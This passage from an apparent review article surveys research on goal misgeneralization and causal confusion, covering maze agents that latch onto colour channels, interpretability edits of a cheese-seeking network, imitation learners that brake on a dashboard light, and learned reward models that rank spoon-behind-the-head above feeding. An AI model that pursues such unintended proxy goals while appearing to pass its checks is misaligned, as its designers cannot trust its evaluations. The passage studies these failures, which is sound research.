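They first noticed that objects can vanish when the game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. Because the agent can't choose a line it can't see, it may have taken the gem every time the line was invisible. If so, its overall rate of 89 per cent for the gem would imply a rate of about 78 per cent when the line was visible, which is a weaker but still clear preference. The line it was trained on must often have been invisible too, so the agent may also have learned a search routine, such as following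 the left-hand wall.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler five-by-five maze, in which the objects had pure colours and stayed visible. It had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, which let them train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. The first of these agents also preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so disappearing lines did not fully explain the preference.

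### From "yellow" to one colour channel

The experimenters then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the network's starting weights and the training levels. Each agent played the same 1,000 new levels. The experimenters recorded which object an agent reached first and how many steps it took, to separate preference from competence. A trained agent needs about 4 steps on average, and a randomly moving one about 96. They found that an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20 per cent of the time, so they counted taking an object 80 per cent of the time as a full preference for it.

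Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred it, although others still took the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost their competence. By the original reasoning, an agent that takes a green line over a yellow gem prefers shape to colour, so changing the line's colour appeared to switch some agents' preference from colour to shape.

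The likely explanation is the way computers store colour. An image reaches the network as three tables of numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue, known as colour channels. Yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line through either of two channels. Against a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
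|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (used in training) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |
| Blue line | invisible | invisible |

An agent that relies on the green channel can't see the red line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that relies on the red channel does the same when the line is green. Both kinds of agent earn full reward in training, and the random seed determines which kind a training run produces.

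The first 100 agents had trained against textured backgrounds, whose colours are unevenly spread across the three channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this was why the red and green lines had given such different results, so they trained another 100 agents against plain black. The two lines then gave much more similar results. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

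If this explanation is right, an agent that prefers green lines to red ones relies on the green channel, so it should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. Across the 100 agents, the first preference did predict the second, accounting for 56 per cent of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56).

This changes the verdict as well as the explanation. Suppose an agent takes a yellow gem over a red line and a green line over a yellow gem, as one relying on the green channel might. If the designers wanted yellow things, the agent passes the original test but fails the one with the green line. If they wanted lines, the results are reversed. The verdict from either test alone therefore depends on what the designers wanted, while running both shows that the agent has misgeneralized in either case.

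### What the colour channels leave unexplained

The colour channels leave 44 per cent of the variation unexplained, and they can't explain some of the preferences at all. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that responded only to brightness there should have no preference between them. Many agents preferred the line, so they must have either responded to its shape as well or avoided the red in the gem.

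One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned about both colour and shape, and that shape mattered more. They also trained 100 agents to reach a red line against black. Such a line appears only in the red channel, so they expected no misgeneralization. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again split about evenly, and the researchers say they can't explain why. It may be a clue that these agents stepped on green and blue lines less often than an agent steps on an invisible object by accident. They may have treated those colours as walls, and if they avoided green, they would have a reason to avoid a yellow line.

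The experimenters inferred the role of the colour channels from the agents' behaviour and didn't trace it inside the networks. They acknowledge that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn anything general about colour or shape, and they expect more complex agents to show a real preference for one or the other.

Their last experiment tested how much agents can differ through luck alone. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Just one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Two others were indifferent between white and yellow lines, as if they ignored the blue channel. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Some oddities will appear by chance in more than 11,000 measurements, and the experimenters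 dismiss one agent's circular colour preferences for that reason. But each measurement covers 1,000 levels, so a strong preference is unlikely to be noise. An evaluator who tests one trained agent therefore learns much more about that agent than about what the same training would produce next time.

### Ratings for colours and shapes

Brown and Young rated objects by which one an agent reached first. They used the Elo system, which also ranks chess players and in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. They then rated each feature by averaging the ratings of all the objects that have it, so the rating for "red" is the average for red objects of six shapes. The outcome of reaching neither object has a rating of zero.

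The researchers trained 12 agents for 3 million steps each, one for every combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on a different red or black object, which produced 96 more agents. A later set of 190 agents trained in mazes that could also contain a second, worthless object.

On average, shape mattered more to the agents than colour, but diamonds mattered less than red or blue. Of two of the simplest agents, the one trained on a red cross valued crosses much more than red things, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly valued red things and only weakly valued diamonds. Brown and Young also fitted a model that estimates how strongly each feature drives generalization. Crosses scored 8.9, rings and plus signs 6.1, blue 4.8, red 4.5, diamonds 3.5 and black 1.6. Black was the colour of the maze walls,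 which probably made it a poor guide to the goal.

Earlier training still affected what agents valued after retraining. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross valued blue things and diamonds more than one trained only on the red cross. When the two goals shared a feature, training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature at the expense of the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross learned to value crosses much less than an agent that started with the red cross. In such cases, reversing the order of the two stages could change what the agent ended up valuing.

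An evaluator who knows only about the last stage of training would list "red" and "cross" as candidate goals and omit "blue" and "diamond". Brown and Young's model, which predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, had an average error of 0.151, where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.368. A version that used only the last stage had an error of 0.204. The full history is therefore a good source of candidate goals, and using it takes little effort for anyone who has the training records.

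By the same measure, the error falls to 0.092 if each agent gets its own rating for each of the 24 objects. It falls to 0.125 if each agent gets only a value for each of the four colours and six shapes, and an object's rating is the sum of its colour and shape values. Colours and shapes thus achieve about 88 per cent of the improvement over guessing that separate object ratings do. The rest depends on particular combinations, such as when an agent's rating for red crosses is higher than the sum of its values for red and for crosses.

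Brown and Young's agents relied mostly on shape, while Ramanauskas and Şimşek's seemed to rely mostly on a colour channel. The two experiments used different networks, images and colours, so neither result shows which features agents generally rely on. With only one seed per agent, a single case like the red cross is also weak evidence, and averages over many agents are more reliable.

### Agents with more than one goal

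Ratings describe an agent's average choices, but an agent may pursue different goals in different situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied agents in a simple environment where the designers could specify some goals, but not others, through an explicit input. The agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and their choice among them was "often inexplicable". Dorn and colleagues propose that subtle features of the environment act as unintended instructions that determine which goal an agent pursues.

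On this account, an attributed goal should be a rule, such as "go to the cheese when it is close and to the corner otherwise". Such a rule is easy to invent after the fact, so it should count only if it predicts choices in new situations. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested a rule of this kind in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They ran one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had been trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five block of squares, in mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

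The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of about 5,000 mazes selected for having a fork where the route to the cheese split from the route to the corner. "Goes to the corner" is therefore wrong for most of these mazes, and "goes to the cheese" is wrong for more than a quarter, including some where the agent reached neither.

Mini and colleagues then predicted the outcome from the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, the straight-line distance between the fork and the cheese, and the walking distance between the fork and the cheese. These predictions were right in 82.4 per cent of mazes not used to fit them. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for the walking distance. This would be odd if the agent were trying only to reach its reward quickly, because cheese just behind a wall may be a long walk away. They conclude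 that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. The three distances together predict the agent's behaviour better than either single goal does, but the researchers chose them from 11 measurements that they had thought of themselves.

### Inside the maze network

In the same study, Mini and colleagues looked for the goal inside the network. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, turns a picture into stacks of grids that roughly keep its layout, so the top right of a grid corresponds to the top right of the maze. Researchers also call these grids channels, but they are different from the picture's colour channels. About halfway through, this network has 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, a total of 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found 11 with high values wherever the cheese was.

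To check that the network used this information, the researchers replaced the numbers in the 11 grids with the ones it had produced for a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 11 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place. The grids thus affect the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, but they must also carry some other information, or the 11 per cent would be close to zero.

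An online post with the same title, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reports a weaker effect across 30 mazes, averaged over the whole maze rather than just the fork. Swapping in numbers from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the probabilities of the agent's moves by 1.26 per cent, compared with 0.88 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 other grids, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. One of the researchers found the effect weaker than he would have expected. But the average includes many squares with only one sensible move, so it probably understates the effect.

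When Mini and colleagues set a single number in one grid to a high value, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right-hand corner. Editing all 11 grids worked slightly better than editing one. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

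Behaviour alone doesn't show whether the agent passes the cheese because it fails to recognize it outside the usual area. The grids mark the cheese in other parts of the maze too, so at least some of the network registers it there. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same network, examined the last convolutional layer, where many grids can be read as directions to go up, right, down or left. Following these directions led to the cheese when it was in its training area, but often led to the top right when it was elsewhere. Somewhere between the middle of the network and this layer, the position of the cheese often stops determining where the agent goes. This supports a verdict of goal misgeneralization rather than failed perception.

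It is harder to say whether the 11 grids are part of what the agent wants or part of what it sees. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the difference, which they call the "cheese vector", as the agent moved around. The agent became much less likely to go to the cheese. Subtracting the vector seems to have hidden the cheese rather than removed a desire for it. A cheese vector from one maze often works in another if the cheese is in nearly the same place, but usually not otherwise, whereas removing a desire should work wherever the cheese is. Adding the vector had no effect, which makes sense if the agent could already see the cheese. But the network may have no separate parts for seeing and wanting. If so, "marks where the cheese is" and "draws the agent to the cheese" describe the same numbers, and choosing between them only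 changes the label.

### Networks with several targets

Newer work suggests that a different task can produce a different arrangement. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarizes a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, examines an agent that had to collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. In a maze without locks, where it could reach anything directly, the agent still took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time.

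The other network had grids for cheese, and some grids in this network's first layer likewise responded to particular objects. In later layers, however, the same grids responded to all the keys and the gem, with higher values for some objects than for others. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate a network's activity into simpler features, showed the same sharing. Adding one constant to every number in a late layer made the agent take the green key first 94 per cent of the time, and subtracting a somewhat larger one made it take the red key first 52 per cent of the time.

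The thesis explains this by the agent's progress through the task. Strongly negative values mark regions the agent has yet to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects each object. Raising all the values therefore resembles a later stage of the game, when the green key is next. When the experimenter set the values in a region to zero, the agent avoided that region whichever object was there. "Goes to the next place in a learned order" therefore describes this agent better than "likes blue keys", and it also predicts what the agent will do after it has the blue key. But it doesn't explain why subtracting a constant leads the agent to the red key, and the thesis leaves that open. Most of the results come from one stage in the training of one small network, and the added constants put that network into states it doesn't normally enter.

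Researchers have also found plans inside an agent. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The network has internal grids of values, each tied to a direction. A high value at a position means that the agent will push a box from there in that grid's direction. The network builds a plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a plan hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, so that another plan can take over.

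A plan is better evidence of a goal than a detector is, because it shows where the agent means to go before it moves. If the CoinRun agent had such plans, an evaluator could see whether they ended at the coin or at the wall. But to find out which property of the final square made the network choose it, the evaluator would still have to change the square's properties one at a time.

### Reading a task from the weights

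Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can find goals by examining a network's internal states. They trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks with artificial data. They then trained a second program to identify each network's task from its raw weights. Neither a linear nor a non-linear version did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can do the same task.

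The attempt to learn each network's training task from raw lists of weights failed with at most 1,000 examples, but this doesn't show that the weights lack the information. A linear network's weights completely determine how it sorts data, so anyone could usually identify its training task by running it on data from both tasks and seeing which it did well. The networks also only sorted data points. They took no actions, and nobody moved them to a new setting where different goals could lead to different behavior.

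Rajcic and Søgaard's more general point is still sound, because a method that finds the goal in one network may miss it in another. The 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line shared a task and a kind of network, yet some apparently relied on the red channel and others on the green. The maze network had grids for cheese, while the network with three keys used the same grids for all its targets. Mini and colleagues avoided this problem by studying one network in detail and measuring its activity in mazes they had designed. This is slower than running a program on the network's weights, and the results tell them little about other networks.

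### Putting a feature into words

A researcher who has found an internal feature still has to describe it. Mini and colleagues chose their 11 grids because they followed the cheese, so "cheese" was in the description from the start. But in mazes where the cheese is the only object of its kind, "the small yellow object" and "the thing that ends the episode" describe what the grids follow equally well. To decide between these descriptions, researchers would have to add a yellow ball to the maze, or cheese that didn't end the episode, and see how the grids responded. If the grids responded to the ball, "cheese" would be the wrong description.

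The choice of words can also hide a feature. A researcher who searched the later layers of the network with three keys for a "blue-key grid" would have found nothing, and might have concluded that the agent had no goal there. In the thesis, tracking the average values of the grids over whole episodes revealed the pattern, without requiring a name for what the grids represented.

Looking inside the agent can't show what goal its designers intended either. Suppose a researcher proves that an agent goes to any line that is bright in the green channel. To judge whether this is the wrong goal, an evaluator has to state the intended goal in terms that cover the same cases, including green lines.

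## Imitation learning: when the choice of inputs creates the error

An agent's designers decide what it will observe, a choice similar to the one an evaluator later makes about how to describe the finished agent. In imitation learning, where a network learns from recordings of an expert instead of from rewards, the choice of inputs can determine whether the resulting policy works. Giving the network more accurate information sometimes makes the policy worse.

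The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. The designers use recordings of an expert to train a network to predict the expert's action from each observation. They check its predictions on recordings kept out of training, then let it act. From then on, the network's own actions, rather than the expert's, affect what it observes next.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A gets an image of the road and the dashboard, while network B gets the same image with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only B drives well on the road, because it has learned to brake for pedestrians while A has learned to brake when the light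 is on.

A hypothetical example shows how A could pass its checks. In a recording of 100 frames, the driver brakes for a pedestrian from frame 41 to frame 50, and the brake light, which lags by one frame, is visible from frame 42 to frame 51. A network that follows the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in frames 41 and 51, so it scores 98 per cent. A network that looks for pedestrians but misjudges five frames scores 95 per cent. On the road, the first network never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

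De Haan and colleagues describe the situation with a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Arrows run from the previous observation and action to everything the driver can see now. The pedestrian is still in the road, and the light is on because the driver was already braking. An arrow also runs from the pedestrian to the driver's present action, but none runs from the light to that action. The light and the braking go together only because both depend on the previous observation and action. These are confounders, common causes that link two things when neither causes the other. Causal confusion occurs when a learner relies on such a link.

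Someone could expose the mistake with an intervention, which here means switching the light on and off by hand. The driver's braking would not change. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that cloning only predicts which action goes with an observation, while the causal question is how the expert's action would change if someone set the state by hand.

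Recordings alone may not be enough to determine which inputs cause an expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues measured how much each input revealed about the expert's action in MountainCar, a simple control task. The two real causes supplied 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and an irrelevant input supplied 0.654. A common statistical method for finding causes looks for inputs that remain informative once the previous moment is known. All three inputs then fell below 0.03 bits, with the irrelevant one highest, so the method would have identified none of them as a cause. The real causes added little because the previous moment almost completely determines the present one.

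### Adding the previous action

The same researchers used MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated hopping robot) and three Atari games to test whether extra information does harm. In one version of each task, the network also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number or as a digit in the corner of the screen. In the other, random noise replaced the number, or the screen had no digit. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

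All the networks predicted the expert's actions on unseen recordings almost perfectly. The networks that weren't given the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action as a digit predicted the expert's actions better than the network without it, but played worse.

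De Haan and colleagues cite results from a more realistic case in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). The networks learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from 2.5 million frames, with the game's navigation system as the expert. One version also received the car's recent path.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
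| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions by the game | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Adding history to the input improved the predictions but cut the distance driven by almost half. Wang and colleagues warn that low perplexity doesn't always mean good driving. De Haan and colleagues call these results strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. The results show that the extra input did harm, but not why, because nobody altered the history by hand to see how the network responded.

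In the benchmark tasks, the experimenters knew which version was the original because they had added the previous action themselves. De Haan and colleagues point out that real problems often have "no privileged 'original' observation space". A camera behind the windscreen records the dashboard unless someone masks it, and it would be odd to call either the masked or the unmasked image the true description of driving.

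### A policy for every graph

The proposed remedy is to learn a policy for every possible set of causes and then find out which one works. If the observation consists of *n* variables, each either influences the expert or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets. With 30 variables, there are over a billion.

A single network learns all the policies. For each training example, the algorithm picks a graph at random, sets the variables that the graph excludes to zero, and gives the network a list of the excluded variables. The network then predicts the expert's action from the remaining variables. After training, giving the network a graph selects a policy.

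The researchers choose between graphs using either trial runs or expert queries. In a trial run, they pick a graph, let its policy act for one episode and record the total reward. From these totals they estimate how much each variable adds to the reward, then use the estimates to judge which graphs are more probable and choose the next one to try. They don't have to try all 2ⁿ graphs, but the method assumes that each variable's contribution is roughly independent of the others. With expert queries, they find the states where the policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and favour the graphs whose policies agree with the answers.

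In MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs found the correct graph within tens of episodes. In the Atari games Pong and UpNDown, they restored performance to the level of networks that had never seen the digit. Expert queries worked in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games. Queries select the variables that explain the expert's choices, while trial runs select the ones that earn reward, so trial runs depend on a reward function that expresses the intended goal.

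Both methods can find the right graph only if the variables separate causes from irrelevant inputs. Suppose the network receives two numbers, *p* for the pedestrian and *l* for the light. Replacing them with *p* + *l* and *p* − *l* loses no information, but no choice of these inputs includes the pedestrian and excludes the light, so all four candidate graphs are wrong. De Haan and colleagues tested this by mixing the MountainCar variables similarly. The score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Philosophers ask which variables a good causal description should use, and in this test a poor choice lowered the score.

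For images, the researchers first used another network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers that were meant to vary independently. Later work tries to avoid this step. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds the search for a graph into the imitation model itself. It turns images into arrays of 153,600 numbers, which is too many to try every graph. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people look to train the network to attend to the same things. Gaze is useful evidence because it comes from people doing the task, although people can also look at things that don't affect what they do.

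### Feedback instead of mistaken causes

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute this diagnosis and argue that the problem is covariate shift, a distribution shift in the network's inputs. A cloned driver makes a small mistake, which changes its next input, and the unfamiliar input leads to another mistake. A network that relies on its previous action is especially vulnerable, because one wrong decision to brake becomes an input that makes it more likely to keep braking.

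The standard bound on this effect grows with the square of the task's length. If a policy errs with probability ε at each step in the expert's situations, its expected total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. If the expert could correct the policy in situations the policy itself reaches, the excess would be closer to Tε. With an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps, the excess would be about one mistake with correction and could be as much as a mistake at every step without it.

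Spencer and colleagues say they "failed to find true confounders" in the 2019 experiments, because the learner could observe all the relevant variables. In the driving example, the light adds no information about what the driver will do if the network's input already shows whether there is a pedestrian. A network able to represent the driver's rule would learn to ignore the light if it were trained by cloning on unlimited recordings of every combination of pedestrian and light. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the error to limited data or an unsuitable network.

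This dispute is partly about labels, since both sides agree that network A relies on the light and will fail on the road. Researchers also disagree about what to call the confounder. De Haan and colleagues use the term for the previous state and action, whereas *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) uses it for the brake light itself.

But the two diagnoses lead to different predictions. If Spencer and colleagues are right, better training should make the previous action harmless in the simple benchmarks. They repeated some of the experiments with 25 demonstrations. In MountainCar, cloning scored −105.4 with the previous action and −107.8 without it, while the expert scored −99.6. That counts against the earlier result for this task. However, average scores were lower with the previous action in two simulated walking tasks, Walker2d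 (4,451 against 5,349) and Ant (2,919 against 3,353). These gaps are uncertain because scores varied widely between runs. The comparison also didn't include Hopper or the Atari games.

Spencer and colleagues also propose a different remedy, ALICE, which keeps all the inputs and gives some demonstrations more weight. It runs the current policy in a simulator, compares how often the policy and the expert visit each kind of state, and retrains with more weight on demonstrations from states the policy visits more often than the expert does. In the recording of 100 frames, the driver faces a pedestrian with the light off only in frame 41. The car that never brakes is in that state whenever it meets a pedestrian, so ALICE would greatly increase the weight of frame 41. This needs no further help from the expert, but it works only if the expert visited every state the policy will reach. If the expert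 missed some of those states and the network can't represent the expert's rule exactly, they agree that someone must ask the expert again.

They also concede de Haan and colleagues' point that cloning will fail even with unlimited data if the learner really cannot observe a confounder.

### When the expert sees more than the learner

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) give an example in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. Drones film cars on a motorway, and a network learns from the film when to accelerate. The film shows the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail lights of the car in front, which the human drivers used. In a simplified version, the position information Z and the tail light L are each 0 or 1, and the right action is 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. The driver sees both and always scores 1. To someone who sees only Z, the driver's two actions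 look equally likely, so a perfect clone chooses between them at random and scores 0.5 on average.

An evaluator who considers only the variables the drone recorded would judge this clone a success, because it reproduces the driver's behaviour exactly. An evaluator who also considers the tail light would find that it makes the wrong choice half the time. More recordings from the drone would not correct this. Zhang and colleagues also prove that imitation is always possible when the expert and the learner share inputs, a result that Spencer and colleagues cite in support of their view.

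Imitation can succeed even when the learner lacks an input that the demonstrator used. In an example from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), drivers respond to car horns that the recordings leave out, but a learner with a full view of the surrounding cars can still imitate the drivers.

If a hidden fact stays the same for a whole episode, a learner might work it out from what has happened so far. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows how cloning can prevent this. In its example, a learner chooses repeatedly between five levers, only one of which is correct. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it, while the learner gets only noisy feedback after each pull.

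Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90 per cent of the time and the feedback is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The learner has no information at first, so it picks a lever at random, say lever 3. It has learned from cloning that levers pulled earlier in an episode are usually correct, because the expert pulled them, so it treats lever 3 as 90 per cent likely to be correct, although the true probability is still 20 per cent. Negative feedback should lower the probability to about 10 per cent, but it lowers the learner's estimate only to 79 per cent. The learner will probably pull lever 3 again and count this as further evidence that the lever is correct. In some of the experiments, after 2,000 steps, such learners were still pulling the lever they had first picked at random.

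Those runs fit both "its goal is to repeat itself" and "it seeks the correct lever but mistakes its own choices for the expert's". The experiments support the second description better, because small changes in how noisy the expert or the feedback was could make the same method find the correct lever. A habit of repetition wouldn't depend on the feedback. Interactive methods, which train the learner on situations it reaches by its own actions, solved the problem whenever the feedback carried any information. Swamy and colleagues found a similar difference in simulated running tasks, where a short history made cloning worse but did not sharply reduce the performance of an interactive method.

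Missing information can make opposite policies look identical. In *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues study expert data that omits the context of each decision. Suppose a clinic's records show that 70 per cent of patients received treatment 1 and 30 per cent treatment 2, but not which of two illnesses each patient had. If 70 per cent had illness A, the doctors may have given treatment 1 for A and treatment 2 for B. If only 30 per cent had A, they may have done the reverse. The records would be the same in both cases, and a learner that chose the wrong policy would give every patient the wrong treatment. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that such pairs of policies exist whenever the context doesn't affect how the situation develops and there are at least as many contexts as actions. In the clinic, knowing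 the share of patients with each illness would be enough to distinguish the two policies.

### Robots with memory

Robots often need a memory, for example to know which drawers they have already searched, and recent work has re-examined why giving them one can make them perform worse. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, ruled out one possible explanation, a shortage of data. They trained policies on an endless supply of new demonstrations from programs written to imitate how people move robot arms. Policies given a history of recent states still predicted the demonstrations better but performed worse than policies without one. Park and Levine leave open whether the policies copied their previous actions or had more ways to encounter unfamiliar inputs. The result doesn't refute Spencer and colleagues, because the demonstrations followed narrow paths and so didn't cover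 every state a learner might reach.

In another of their experiments, the inputs contained the same information and differed only in scale, for instance with position values multiplied by 10 or 0.1. The policies had almost the same prediction errors on the demonstrations, but their success rates differed substantially. Changing the units can therefore change the policy a network learns, even though an evaluator would see the change as only a relabelling.

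*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the error to poor coverage of possible histories, because their number grows exponentially with their length and demonstrations include only a few. In one task, a robot had to enter a seven-digit password, so it had to track how many buttons it had pressed. The researchers trained the network to report that number as well. Its count became more accurate on new expert demonstrations, but on the robot's own runs the count's accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent and the robot's success rate fell from 55.5 to 19.0 per cent. An evaluator who had checked only the expert's demonstrations would have concluded that the network kept count.

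One solution is to replace the full history with a few key moments, such as each press of a button. A separate vision model picks out these moments using criteria that the designers write for each task. In tests on real robots, success rates were 70 per cent higher than with the best alternative. The method depends on the designers correctly identifying which past events matter, because the network does not discover this itself.

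*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) describes tests in which the same scene calls for different actions depending on what happened before. In one, a robot must put an object back where it came from after the experimenters restore the scene so that nothing visible shows where that was. In a simpler controlled task, memory had the right effect on average but the wrong one in 21.7 per cent of cases for one kind of policy and 10 per cent for another.

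### A reflex or a goal

None of these failures has to involve a wrong goal. Cloning trains a network to predict actions and doesn't require it to pursue an outcome. The car that brakes when the light is on is best described as a device with a fixed rule. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, its failure would be a capability failure if the list of devices includes that rule. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it would be goal misgeneralization only if the car did some non-trivial task well, and "leave the brake as it is" is too trivial to count.

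*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It says that earlier work treated causal confusion as a reason agents fail to learn goal-directed behaviour at all, but that causal confusion can also lead them to pursue the wrong goal, as in CoinRun.

Cloned policies can produce borderline cases of goal misgeneralization. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to track the bowl instead of the cup, or to infer the cup's position from the bowl's. If someone then moves the bowl away from the cup, in either case the robot might reach smoothly for an empty spot beside the bowl. An evaluator could say that the robot's goal is to reach that spot, that it wants the cup but is wrong about the cup's location, or that it has only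 a reflex tied to the bowl.

Moving the bowl shows which object controls the arm but doesn't distinguish between these accounts. Blocking the arm's usual path would help, since a robot with a goal should find another way to the same place, while a simple reflex would fail. If the robot then looked for the cup when its hand closed on nothing, that would be evidence that it wants the cup. A clone could pass such tests if the demonstrations included enough detours and corrections to learn from. So cloning doesn't rule out goals, but a policy's use of the wrong input isn't enough to show that it has one.

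### Confusion in learned rewards

The case for a wrong goal is stronger when the confused network supplies the reward for another agent. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on pairs of robot movements, with the better movement in each pair labelled. They computed the labels from a known true reward. They then trained policies by reinforcement learning on the learned rewards and compared them with policies trained on the true reward.

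| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards ranked the bad policies above the good ones, so the reinforcement learning had correctly optimized the rewards it was given. In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples showed the spoon in front of the person's face. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have used the distance. The two agree in front of the face, but the signed difference is negative behind the head, so the model gave a higher reward for moving the spoon there than for feeding the person.

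Tien and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, in which the true reward is present throughout training. They are right if the policy is considered alone, because its failure is then misspecification. But an evaluator could treat the reward model and the policy as one system that learned from the labels. In the main experiments, the labels correctly ranked the movements in that system's training data. In new situations, the system skilfully pursued something else, which looks much more like goal misgeneralization. The verdict depends on whether the reward model counts as part of the agent or part of its training.

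In the reaching task, removing inputs irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint angles, greatly improved the resulting policy. This didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading input was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the reward model needed. In a separate set of runs, the robot fed the person successfully 97.3 per cent of the time when the reward model's inputs included information about the food, and 4 per cent when they didn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food.

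In the scratching task, the reward model had all the information it needed, but neither more data nor a larger network was enough to make it work. Performance improved dramatically only when the researchers added an input called "scratched", which indicated whether the robot had just performed a successful scratch, even though the model could in principle have calculated this from its existing inputs.

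## Image classifiers: shape or texture

It can be as hard to tell what a network that names the object in a photograph has learned as it is for a game-playing agent. Several properties of the training images may predict the right answer, and only unusual test images show which ones the network uses. Since 2018, researchers have disagreed about whether a standard kind of image network recognizes objects by shape or by texture. The verdict has changed several times as they changed the test images, the scoring and the definition of "shape".

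### Shortcuts and the intended solution

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that "perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions. Some rules that fit the training images also work on new images from the same source. These include both shortcuts and the intended solution, but only the intended solution still works when the images change systematically.

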